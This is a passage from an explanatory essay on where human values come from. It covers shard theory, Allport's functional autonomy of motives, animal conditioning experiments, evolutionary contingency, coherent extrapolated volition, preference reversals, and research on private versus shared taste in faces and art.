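It also begins to affect her plans. Anna considers going on holiday in the week of Tom's operation and foresees him coming home to an empty flat. This thought activates the shard, which makes the holiday less appealing, while her liking for sunshine makes it more appealing. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for and against plans, a metaphor for how strongly each one affects the choice.

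Years later, Tom has moved abroad, and their old manager blames him for an accident that was the manager's fault. Only Anna saw what happened. She will probably miss out on a promotion if she speaks up, and Tom may never hear that she did. She speaks up anyway, because past rewards have made her care about Tom himself and she can foresee that her account will clear his name. If she wanted only the reward of his smile, she would have no reason to speak.

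On this theory, rewards shape what people want, but people do not necessarily want the rewards themselves. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope points out that people do not want brain surgery that would convince them everything was going well, although it would presumably satisfy whatever in the brain registers success. He also thinks values affect which plans come to mind. For example, someone who wonders how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body into the street.

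Pope explains endorsement in a similar way. People treat a part of their thinking as one of their values when others encourage it and they themselves want to keep it. Someone who programs better in Python than in JavaScript might happily take a pill that reversed this, but would not want one that made them a worse person. Pope used to think that a person's shards would make every useful bargain with one another, until the person behaved as though they had a single consistent utility function. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the brain would have to predict every situation it would face.

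ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The review finds that the theory's emphasis on context suits conditioning, but that it neglects top-down influences on learning. For example, a woman might read one book about factory farming and never eat meat again, though nobody has ever rewarded her for refusing it. Pope and Turner could answer that she already cared about animals and only learned a new fact about them. That is plausible, but it means that reasoning plays a large part in deciding what an existing value requires, and the theory describes this reasoning in much less detail than it describes the effect of a reward such as a smile.

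### Concepts that carry feeling

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has previously received rewards. Because of those rewards, the concepts carry good or bad feelings, and people value what falls under them for its own sake. These feelings may be one way the brain stores its value function, the learned estimate of how much reward will follow.

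How situations look is a poor guide to whether such a concept should cover them. Sotala cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented two screens similarly if their expected scores were similar, even when the screens looked different. Human emotions also group physically dissimilar events. The death of a parent and the birth of a child can both make someone sad if that person feels they have lost something they valued.

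The definition also helps explain how people apply old values to new things. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this impractical, so Congress opened the airways to the public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Knowing that landowners preferred to own everything above them was not enough to predict whether they would mind. Someone who also knew what they valued about owning land could have seen that they were giving up very little.

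To show that the feeling depends on circumstances, Sotala describes an experiment on rats, which normally dislike very salty tastes. When their bodies ran short of salt, they came to like the taste, and they began to want it even before they had tasted it in that state. The simplest version of the view that values come from past rewards can't easily explain this, because the taste had only ever been unpleasant, so no reward could have strengthened the wish for it. The rats had learned what taste to expect, but a built-in response to their bodies' needs must have determined how they felt about it.

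Sotala concentrates on what people like, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion than to a value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Under his definition, an addict's wish to quit could be a negative feeling about the idea of being a drug user. Sotala acknowledges that the definition does not fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway, and that in 2016 it was not specific enough to make new predictions.

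### When the original reward stops

Concepts differ in whether they keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. Sotala's definition allows for this but does not determine which concepts will last. Psychologists had been arguing about this question for decades. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, gives examples of motives that outlast their original reasons. A former sailor, now a wealthy banker, may have first loved the sea only because it earned him a living, yet he longs for it more than ever. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job even when careful work loses him money. A young mother looks after a baby she did not want because she fears the neighbours and the law. In time she loves the child, and she stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal and the neighbours blame her for it.

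Allport called this the *functional autonomy* of motives. An adult's motive grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it, just as a grown tree no longer lives on its seed. He wanted to explain individual people, and thought no list of basic instincts could account for the variety of their goals.

However, learned reinforcers usually fade when the reward stops. Allport himself says that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never follows. In *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, rats learned to press a lever six or seven times during a light or sound that signalled sugar, and less than once just before the signal began. When the sugar stopped coming, they pressed less and less. If the sailor loved the sea only as a sign of wages, his love should also have faded once it stopped bringing them.

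Another reward may have taken over, as with the man who still loves his morning walk years after the bakery has closed. Allport came close to this explanation when he replied to the psychologist William McDougall, who had asked why people don't develop a passion for walking or getting dressed, since they practise both every day. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while they are still improving at it, and that nobody ever finishes with art, science or love. He cited experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks, even against considerable opposition. If improving and finishing things are rewarding in themselves, the workman still gets a reward for his careful work. This may well be true of many lasting interests, but it is hard to disprove because a theorist can always suggest another reward. It also doesn't obviously explain the banker, who is not getting any better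 at sailing.

A better explanation for the banker is that he has never tested his feelings about the sea. Expectations fade when they are disappointed, and his expectations of the sea never are, because he stays in his office. There is good evidence for this in animals. *The Winding Road to Relapse* describes a common procedure in which rats press a lever for a drug that always comes with a particular signal. The experimenters then withhold both the drug and the signal until the rats press much less. If pressing now brings back the signal alone, the rats start again. They had learned that the lever no longer worked, but had no chance to learn that the signal no longer came with the drug. Fears can last for the same reason, because someone who turns down every invitation to the zoo never finds out that the snakes there are harmless. But this does not explain values that people act on every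 day.

A week after the rats had largely stopped responding to the signals for sugar, they responded to them again, especially to one that the experimenters had always presented alone during the unrewarded sessions. This is good evidence that fading does not simply erase what an animal has learned. However, this kind of recovery is more like a relapse into craving than like loyalty to a friend.

Habits can also outlast the reward. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports on rats trained for a long time to press a lever for a sweet drink, with or without alcohol. The experimenters then gave some of them the drink together with a drug that causes nausea. In a test where pressing produced nothing, these rats did not press significantly less than the others. Failing to find a difference is not strong evidence that there is none, but Allport cites similar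 cases, such as rats that kept taking a long path to food for a time after they had learned a short one. The main objection is that having a habit is not the same as caring. People flick light switches out of habit during a power cut without caring about the switches, and Anna had no habit of defending Tom to his old manager because she had never had to do it before.

Another explanation from shard theory is that people who hold a value can foresee what would weaken it and act to prevent it. For example, when Anna notices that she and Tom are losing touch, she rings him. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the writer describes taking the drug ketamine before studying maths. The experience was rewarding, so the theory would seem to predict a new habit, but the writer ended up opposed to doing it again, because they had also learned something about where it might lead and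 disliked this given the values they already had. This is one person's interpretation of one experience, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments on rats, although it concerns something much closer to a value.

These explanations are compatible, and different ones may be right for different values. The animal experiments are most useful for explaining longings for things people have lost. Loyalty like Anna's probably comes from a mixture of continuing rewards and her own efforts to keep the friendship going, and we can learn little about those efforts from rats pressing levers.

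### Learning is easier for some things than for others

The story of Anna and Tom also assumes that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. But animals learn some associations more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and R. A. Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some of the rats then became ill, from radiation or an injection of lithium, and others got a shock to their feet. When the researchers later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the rats that had been shocked avoided the light and noise more. Neither the taste being easier to learn about nor the illness being a stronger punishment would alone explain this difference.

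Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals turned the paper down, and that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Again, the rats learned to avoid pellets by size after shock and by taste after illness.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes a more serious problem with the original experiment, which had no control groups. Illness might have made the rats wary of any taste for a while, and shock might have made them wary of lights and noises, without the rats connecting the two events. Michael Domjan and Van Miller found both effects, but they disappeared within six hours. They then gave some rats both an illness and a shock, a day apart, with only one of these following the taste or light. Several days later, the rats almost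 completely avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before shock. They showed no sign of having learned to connect taste with shock or light with illness.

Adult rats might have learned from experience that food can make them ill and that external things can cause pain. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested one-day-old rats, using the feel of a surface because the pups' eyes and ears were still closed. Illness put the pups off a taste but not a surface, and shock did the reverse. The bias toward linking illness with taste and shock with touch is very probably built in, though it is not absolute. The Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt* notes that animals can also learn to connect a taste with a shock, but this takes repeated experience and does not last as well.

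Similarly, a man who gets food poisoning at a restaurant may be disgusted by oysters for years but not by the song that was playing when he ate them. Someone who knew only the order of events that evening and how bad he felt could not have predicted this. Pope can accept such biases. He told AXRP that genes set up the brain's initial structure and specify some circuits exactly, but he thinks most of this structure contains little information about behaviour. However, the more of these biases there are, the closer his theory comes to the theories it was meant to replace.

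Keller and Marian Breland found another limit on learning while working as animal trainers. They had studied under the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and used food rewards to train animals for fairs, zoos and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) report that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and that the method worked on a wide range of behaviour but also failed in ways they had not expected.

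A raccoon being trained to drop a coin into a metal box for food easily learned to pick up the coin but was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and this behavior got worse even though it earned no food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first did so eagerly. After some weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not get enough to eat. Making it hungrier did not help. At least a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide instead dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

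Breland and Breland called this *instinctive drift*. They concluded that trained behaviour tends to drift towards whatever the species naturally does to get food, even if this delays the food. In nature, raccoons rub and wash their food, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought these cases resembled the learning of Pavlov's dogs. On their account, the animals began to treat the coins as food because coins regularly came before food. If so, the pig paid so much attention to a wooden coin because of its own history with coins and food, but it rooted the coin because that is how pigs naturally get food.

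The cases come from commercial work that had no controls and few exact counts, and most of the training evidently succeeded. The fact that a pig pushes a coin about with its snout also doesn't show that it values doing so. Still, the rewards favoured carrying the coins quickly, so anyone who knew only the pigs' full history of reward would have expected them to keep doing that.

### Shared histories and single lives

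Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the worry with Pope that if shards depend on what people happen to learn, and in what order, people's values should be very hard to predict. Pope accepts that people's values differ with their "within-lifetime training data", but he doesn't think that small accidents change everything. He cites research in which several kinds of image-recognition program learned to classify pictures in much the same order. If brains resemble these programs in this respect, people with similar experiences should come to care about similar things.

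Almost every child depends on adults, gets hurt by falling over, enjoys company and has to share things. These shared experiences could lead people everywhere to value friendship, without any built-in concept of a friend. The same may be true of the seven kinds of cooperation that Curry and colleagues found people praising in 60 societies. Worldwide agreement on some values is therefore compatible with shard theory.

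People who grow up in the same culture share still more of their history. Sotala gives an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about temples in Orissa, India. Foreigners and dogs may stand near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may go into the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who spend years following such rules may later find the idea of sacredness obvious, without anyone having argued for it. A theorist who knew both the reward function and what a typical childhood there was like could perhaps predict what most adults in the town would care about. The reward function alone would not be enough, because it contains no information about the temple.

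Knowing people's typical experiences is not enough to work out what one person values. Sotala suggests that a machine could begin by finding out what rewards someone, and then map their concepts and the feelings these carry. But two people who now enjoy all the same things may have come to value different things in the past. Even the order in which they face moral problems could matter. Suppose a woman has to choose between honesty and loyalty when a friend cheats in an exam, and she reports him. Her sense of loyalty might be a little weaker the next time she needs it. If she had first faced a case in which loyalty won, she might have protected him instead.

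Pope told AXRP that the best way to give an AI good values is to have it form them as people do, as far as possible, rather than to list them. He compares this to copying a painting by hand, which reproduces the colours less exactly than a photograph but may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork, even if the painter never thought of it. By his own theory, however, values depend on experience as well as on how the brain learns, and a machine would not have a human childhood. Pope replies that the AI need not end up with anybody's exact values so long as it wants to go on being good, which he thinks is much simpler to learn.

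Allport drew a more practical conclusion, that psychologists paid too much attention to the origins of motives and should study them in their present form, because whatever moves people now exists now. The banker's longing for the sea may have begun with his wages as a young man, but psychologists don't need to know what he earned to find out whether he misses it. They can ask him or notice where he goes on holiday.

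## The view that evolution explains values but cannot supply them

Some writers think that Allport's advice, to study motives as they are now, applies to the whole species. They accept that natural selection built the human brain, and that this explains why people love their children and enjoy company. But they doubt that anyone could work out what people value from natural selection, because it could have produced other values just as easily, so they would rather ask people. More radical sceptics doubt that asking would work either, because they think people often have no settled values to report and make up many of their preferences when asked.

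### Two rules that selection could not tell apart

Even complete knowledge of ancestral life might not be enough to identify a drive. Suppose that among our ancestors, everyone whose face you knew well would also help you if you were in trouble. Selection could then have produced a liking for company in at least two ways. A "face rule" rewards people for seeing familiar faces, and a "helper rule" rewards them for contact with anyone who would help them.

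| Situation | Face rule | Helper rule |
|---|---|---|
| An evening by the fire with one's own band | 1 | 1 |
| Lost alone in the forest | 0 | 0 |
| Among strangers from a hostile band | 0 | 0 |
| An evening alone with a favourite television presenter | 1 | 0 |
| A letter from a devoted friend one has never met | 0 | 1 |

The rules give the same rewards in every ancestral situation, so people with either rule would have learned the same habits and left the same number of descendants on average. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, both rules give the same E[F(h)], because the average covers only ancestral environments. Today, a widower with the face rule might be content in front of the television, while one with the helper rule would be lonely there but delighted by his letters. To predict how people would respond to living alone, we would need to know which rule they have, and we could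 not learn that from any discovery about ancestral environments.

Real drives would rarely match so neatly. Some of our ancestors must have known an enemy's face well, and selection could have acted on the difference. But if such cases were rare or unimportant, chance would have had more influence on the result. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated creatures, for instance, came to dislike movement in some runs and to enjoy it in others. Evidence about which rule people have would come from living people. A neuroscientist might find the circuit, or a psychologist might study people who live alone, although different preferences can lead to the same behaviour.

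Nate Soares makes a similar argument about kindness in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kind people presumably had more children because others trusted and allied with them. But a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others found easy to read, could have brought many of the same benefits without any concern for others. Species that evolve to care about their companions could still differ greatly in how far their members adopt one another's aims, how long their patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating make them angry.

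*Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. They might sense instinctively that one individual shares 50 per cent of their origins and another only 12.5 per cent, and form alliances on that basis without feeling kinship with strangers. In humans, friendship, romantic love and family love seem to have blurred into a more general goodwill. This is speculation, but the formula for inclusive fitness would apply to those aliens exactly as it does to us, so the formula alone cannot explain why some people risk their lives for strangers.

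### The disputed case of music

By-products are even harder to deduce. A by-product added nothing to fitness, so a theorist could predict it only by knowing how the underlying mechanisms work and what else would trigger them. Music may be an important example. The psychologist Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake" because he thinks it gives pleasure by stimulating several mental abilities that evolved for other purposes.

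Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, argue that music began as an adaptation. A group that sings and drums in close time gives others good evidence that it is large and well coordinated. A parent who sings to a baby gives it good evidence that someone is paying attention. Mehr and colleagues offer six reasons to doubt that music is a by-product:

- Song-like calls have evolved separately in birds, marine mammals, primates and insects.
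- Music occurs throughout a representative sample of human societies.
- It has a complex structure, partly like grammar.
- Newborns are sensitive to rhythm and melody.
- The brain shows some specialisation for music, and some people have a specific deficit such as tone-deafness.
- Flutes are at least 40,000 years old.

They accept that none of these is enough by itself. Several would also be expected if music were a by-product of language, which is itself universal, ancient, highly structured and something babies respond to early. Specialisation in the brain is not decisive either, because practised readers have an area that responds especially to written words, and writing is much too recent for the area to have evolved for it. Steve Stewart-Williams argues in *Making music* (2021) that the default explanation should remain that music is a by-product until the evidence for an adaptation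 is very strong.

In 2025 Kim Hill and Manvir Singh reported that the Northern Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, had lost both dancing and songs for babies. Hill, an anthropologist, spent 3,000 nights studying them between 1977 and 2020, according to Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is from a Land Without Lullabies*. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) compares dancing and lullabies to making fire, which people have to invent and learn, rather than to smiling. Singh said the finding does not rule out genetic adaptations for dancing or for responding to lullabies, but that culture does more to keep such customs going than he had suspected. Mehr and colleagues could therefore be right about the origin of lullabies, but a theorist who inferred from it that parents everywhere sing to their babies would be wrong.

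Their theory also attributes most of what people love about music to culture. Mehr and colleagues think that adaptations supplied basic features such as melody and rhythm, and that cultures built the variety of music from them. A woman who listens to a string quartet through headphones is neither impressing a rival group nor soothing a baby. Someone who knew only about the adaptations could perhaps predict that people would like a steady beat, but not that they would want string quartets.

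### Running evolution again

If human evolution started again with different accidents, the new people might value much the same things as we do. In that case, the problems our ancestors faced would explain most of our values, and a theorist might hope to deduce our values from those problems. If the new people valued quite different things, the theorist would also have to know about the accidents.

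*Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* considers whether engineers could simulate human evolution on a computer to produce an AI with tolerable values, and puts the chance that this is a good idea at less than 20 per cent. A common objection is that values are fragile, so getting most of them right is not enough, just as a telephone number with one wrong digit does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. People who kept all their values except the love of novelty, for example, might repeat one perfect experience for ever. The essay replies that even if the list of values is fragile, the process that produced it may not be. Perhaps fewer than 100 features of our evolution, possibly including lasting bonds between mates, would be enough to produce creatures whose considered wishes were half as good as ours by our own standards.

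That number is a guess, but there are reasons to think that shared problems narrow the range of possible values. Animals that meet the same companions repeatedly can gain by cooperating and avoiding cheats. One reader of the essay expects concern for fair dealing to emerge wherever agents are in this position, even without anything like a full simulation of evolution. Soares does not share this optimism but mentions some evidence for it. If a simple change could make people both more callous and more successful, selection should have made everybody callous by now. Most people are not callous, probably because others are quite good at recognising someone who doesn't care about them.

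Another reader thought the result would depend on where evolution restarted. Starting from chimpanzees might well lead to values fairly similar to ours, but starting from the first RNA, the molecule that may have carried the earliest genes, probably would not.

The repeated evolution of song is about as close as nature comes to such an experiment. Animals in separate lineages evolved song and use it to win mates and defend territory, so similar problems did lead to similar behaviour. But nobody could work out what people enjoy in Bach by studying crickets. The reader who expected cooperation to emerge also doubted that even a good simulation of evolution would reliably reproduce the human concept of beauty. Shared problems probably explain why people want companions and fair treatment better than they explain which faces, tunes or stories people love.

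Even a moral value may depend on historical accidents. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that the campaign against slavery owed much to the Christian belief that God had made all people, and that humanity might not have come to believe in equal worth without some such religion. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species (an illustrative figure) cared about outsiders. Historians may disagree about how necessary Christianity was, but if the argument is even partly right, a theorist would need to know a good deal of religious history to predict one of the values many people now hold most firmly.

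We can't rerun human evolution, and we have only one human species to learn from. But billions of people have each grown up with a slightly different brain in different surroundings, as Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. Though he is interested in what this implies for AI, it is also a good reason to study people rather than their evolutionary origins.

### What people would want if they knew more

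Anyone who proposes to consult people has to decide what to do when those people are mistaken. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew better.

Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. To explain the third condition, he supposes that Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, the idea would horrify him, so his volition does not include the murder. The fourth condition accounts for how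 people change their minds by arguing and living with one another.

Yudkowsky's procedure starts from whole human minds as they are now, regardless of how they came to be that way. Evolution has almost no part in it, although he has written at length about how evolution gave people many different desires. He expects any list of those desires to be incomplete. If people had 245 drives and a machine served only ten of them, it might keep everyone safe but take away their freedom.

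The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so the result would be rather like Dearnaley's partial ordering, which leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might want the AI to prevent their death but disagree about pizza toppings, in which case it should not interfere with the toppings. Yudkowsky thinks a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

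The main difficulty is that the extrapolation may have no single result. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability *spread*, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He calls inconsistency *muddle*, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is today.

Reflection can increase the spread, because a decision about what sort of person to be affects many later decisions. Soares describes someone who loves to sneer at the other side but feels a slight doubt about it. On reflection he may heed the doubt, even though the pleasure is much stronger. We can also imagine him concluding that the doubt was only timidity. Both versions of him could know all the same facts, and it isn't clear which one the AI should obey.

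Combining the wishes of different people raises another problem. Under one method, people's representatives would bargain, and if they failed to agree, a person chosen at random would control everything. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this. Suppose that 99 per cent of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, and the other 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. For an ordinary person, the expected value of the random choice is about

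0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than a future worth nothing, so the majority would concede almost everything to avoid the draw. Yudkowsky agreed that bargaining should not start from there. A different starting point would produce a different outcome, even if nobody's wishes changed.

Yudkowsky would have the AI leave the future open wherever people's wishes do not agree. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely". Arbital adds that a method that found no general agreement even about survival would probably be a silly one. This is reasonable, but it means that the designers use their present judgement to decide which extrapolations to believe. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions in turn, since one might eventually pass only because nobody could see its faults.

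### Preferences that depend on the question

Fred at least wanted the diamond all along. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the researchers asked about them. They used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
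| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

People often chose to play a safe bet over a long shot, but often asked more for the long shot when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

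Suppose Carol prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but thinks the safe bet is worth $3.90 and the long shot $5. You could sell her the long shot for $5, let her exchange it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3.90. She would have agreed to every trade, but would have no bet and $1.10 less than she started with. Most people would soon notice, and they usually demand more for a thing than they would pay for it. Still, Carol's choice and her prices cannot both accurately measure how much she values the bets.

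Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the $16 they might win and adjust too little for the poor odds, whereas people choosing between the bets focus more on the odds. If this explanation is right, Carol has no stored ranking of the two bets but constructs one when she needs it, and the question she is asked affects the result.

Preferences can also be circular. Arbital gives the example of someone who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. You could help him by offering all three at once, by finding out which he would enjoy most, or by explaining the circle and asking what he wants you to do about it. These methods might give different answers about the toppings, and his reply to the explanation might depend on its wording, but he would certainly prefer a pizza that was not poisoned.

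The bets differ in average value by one cent, so a small shift in attention can reverse the choice. The experiments are good evidence that people lack exact preferences between nearly equal options, but hardly evidence that a father has no settled preference between his daughter's life and $16.

### Are human values only a description?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks "human values" are a theorist's construct. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which we could count as one mountain, two or three, depending on how closely we look. He counts about 20 theories of human values among AI safety researchers alone. Each might be consistent, but machines that relied on different theories would learn different things.

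Turchin also doubts that anyone could separate a person's values from the rest of the mind. If a man says he likes poetry, we still don't know whether he writes it or reads it, how often, or whether he prefers Homer or his girlfriend's poems. A short list of values is too vague to predict what he will do, but adding every such detail would turn it from a list of values into a description of a large part of his brain.

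His other main argument is that circumstances often predict behaviour better than values do. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson studied theology students who passed a slumped man on their way to give a talk. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, but only 10 per cent of those in a hurry did. Turchin also cites a finding that personal traits and past behaviour correlate at no more than about 0.3 with what someone does in a new situation, so they account for at most about 9 per cent of the variation. However, the hurried students may have cared both about helping and about not keeping people waiting. The experiment shows that circumstances can easily affect which concern people act on, but it doesn't show that the students had no values.

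One of Turchin's readers replied that almost everyone, at almost any moment, wants to avoid being injured, bereaved or hated by all their friends. Turchin answered that a complete and safe list of such wishes would be hard to write. That is true, but the wishes on an incomplete list would still be real.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, explain the inconsistencies differently. They think people have values but do not fully know them. A woman may say, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was only trying to please my father." She is saying that she was wrong about her own values, and Wentworth and Lorell take this way of speaking as evidence that the brain contains beliefs about its own values. In their view, people revise those beliefs using felt reward as evidence.

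They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Someone tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then she learns what it is, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. She hears that it is healthy and raises her opinion again, without any new pleasure, because she already values health. Finally, she partly discounts her disgust because she realizes that her aversion to putting insects in her mouth is automatic and would produce the disgust whether or not the dish conflicted with anything she cared about.

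Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose, for example, that the woman initially thinks the dish is as likely to suit her values as not. If she knows nothing about the insects, she might expect to feel disgust 10 per cent of the time at a dish that suits her values and 60 per cent of the time at one that doesn't. Feeling disgusted would then lower the probability that the dish suits her values to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent. If she knows that insects disgust her anyway, she might expect disgust 80 per cent of the time at a dish that suits her values and 90 per cent of the time at one that doesn't. The probability is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 47 per cent, so she learns very little from her disgust.

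On this view, Carol's choice and her prices might be two poor estimates of the same value. But someone with no settled values would also keep changing her mind. One reader objected that learning about something implies that there is a fact for one's beliefs to approach, whereas desires might just keep shifting. When a different reader asked where values themselves come from, Wentworth replied that he and Lorell do not yet understand what makes a value real. He compared beliefs about one's values to a belief about where the dog is in his apartment, which can be wrong about the place and still concern something real, provided there is a dog. He thinks some of a person's beliefs about their values may concern something real while others do not.

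This position seems the most plausible. There is a fact about whether Carol values her children, but there may be no fact about which bet she values more. If people reached the same view after hearing the arguments in different orders and wordings, and then kept to it, that would be evidence of a real value. The wish not to be poisoned would pass this test, but the circular pizza preferences might well fail it.

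Wentworth and Lorell's account also gives evolutionary psychology a modest use, because learning where a feeling came from can change how much weight someone gives it. The woman's aversion to insects may be partly learned, since many Mexicans eat the larvae with pleasure, but she can still discount it once she knows its origin. As with opinions about incest, though, the origin alone does not settle whether to discount a feeling. Her love for her children has an equally good evolutionary explanation, and she has no wish to discount it.

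## How much people differ in what rewards them

Many Mexicans enjoy the ant larvae that disgust other diners. The more that people's rewards vary like this, the less of what any one person wants would be covered by a list of evolved drives. Psychologists have measured these differences most carefully for beauty, because they can show hundreds of people the same pictures and ask how much they like each one. Faces are a useful test, since many evolutionary psychologists think the sense of facial beauty evolved to guide people towards good mates. If evolution gave everyone the same tastes in anything, it should have given them the same tastes in faces.

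### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose people rate three faces 3, 4 and 5 out of 7 on average. Ruth rates them 3, 4 and 7, and does the same a week later. The differences between the averages reflect shared taste, and Ruth's two extra points for the third face reflect her private taste, because she gives them both times. If she had given that face 7 in the first week and 5 in the second, some of the two extra points would be *noise*, such as the effect of a passing mood. Researchers cannot separate private taste from noise unless people rate everything at least twice.

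Many researchers had concluded that people largely agree about faces, because one group's average ratings closely match another's. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, showed why this does not follow. Averaging cancels out individual disagreements. Even if the ratings of any two judges correlate at only 0.10, the average of 80 judges should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of 80 others. Hönekopp therefore had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart, and divided the variation in their ratings into parts. Leaving out noise, the private share is

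private share = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

In the first experiment, the private variance was 0.69 and the shared variance 0.72, so the private share was 0.49. The other two experiments gave similar results.

| Judges | Faces | Private share |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 white adults in Germany | 77 white faces | 0.49 |
| 31 Asian, Black and white adults | 60 faces, 20 from each group | 0.56 |
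| 100 students | 54 white faces | 0.44 |

Some judges gave nearly every face low marks. These figures exclude that tendency, because such judges may only be using the scale differently. Counting it as private taste would raise the shares to between 0.57 and 0.65. Hönekopp thinks the tendency partly reflects a real difference in taste, since judges who gave low marks also tended to spend less time looking at the faces.

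Average ratings conceal a good deal of disagreement between judges. In the second experiment, at least one judge ranked the face with the highest average first out of 60, while another ranked it thirtieth. This affects how researchers should test for adaptations. If a liking for symmetrical faces is an adaptation, almost everyone who would benefit from it should have it. Researchers usually check only whether symmetrical faces get higher average ratings, which could happen if 60 per cent of people liked symmetry and the rest were indifferent. Hönekopp recommends counting how many judges show the preference.

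The private share of about half depends on which faces people compare. It rose to 0.84 when Hönekopp looked only at faces of middling attractiveness, and fell to 0.35 when he looked only at the most and least attractive. Private variance hardly changed, but there was much more shared variance when the faces differed greatly. The same should be true of other things people care about. Nearly everyone prefers a good dinner to starvation, but the choice between two good dinners is largely a matter of private taste. This supports Dearnaley's expectation that people will agree that prosperity is better than extinction, and explains why his partial ordering gives so little guidance about which kind of prosperity to choose.

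### From faces to paintings

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract artworks. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the private share was about 40 per cent for faces and 75 per cent for art. The others tried to judge what other people would like. This made their ratings more alike, but the private share for art was still about 70 per cent, so they had little shared idea of what art other people would like.

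Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared how much people agree in their taste for faces, landscapes, architecture and paintings. People agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about buildings and art. Each person's own judgments were about equally consistent in all four categories, so the disagreement about art was not just noise. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes a further test, with the same pattern of results, in which people could keep a picture on the screen by pressing keys rapidly. This is better evidence about reinforcers than ratings are, because people were working to see the pictures.

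Vessel suggests people agree more about faces and landscapes because judgements about them have consequences in daily life. An evolutionary psychologist might add that our ancestors had to choose mates and places to live long before anyone painted. But people also have more similar experience of faces than of abstract art, so learning could also explain the result.

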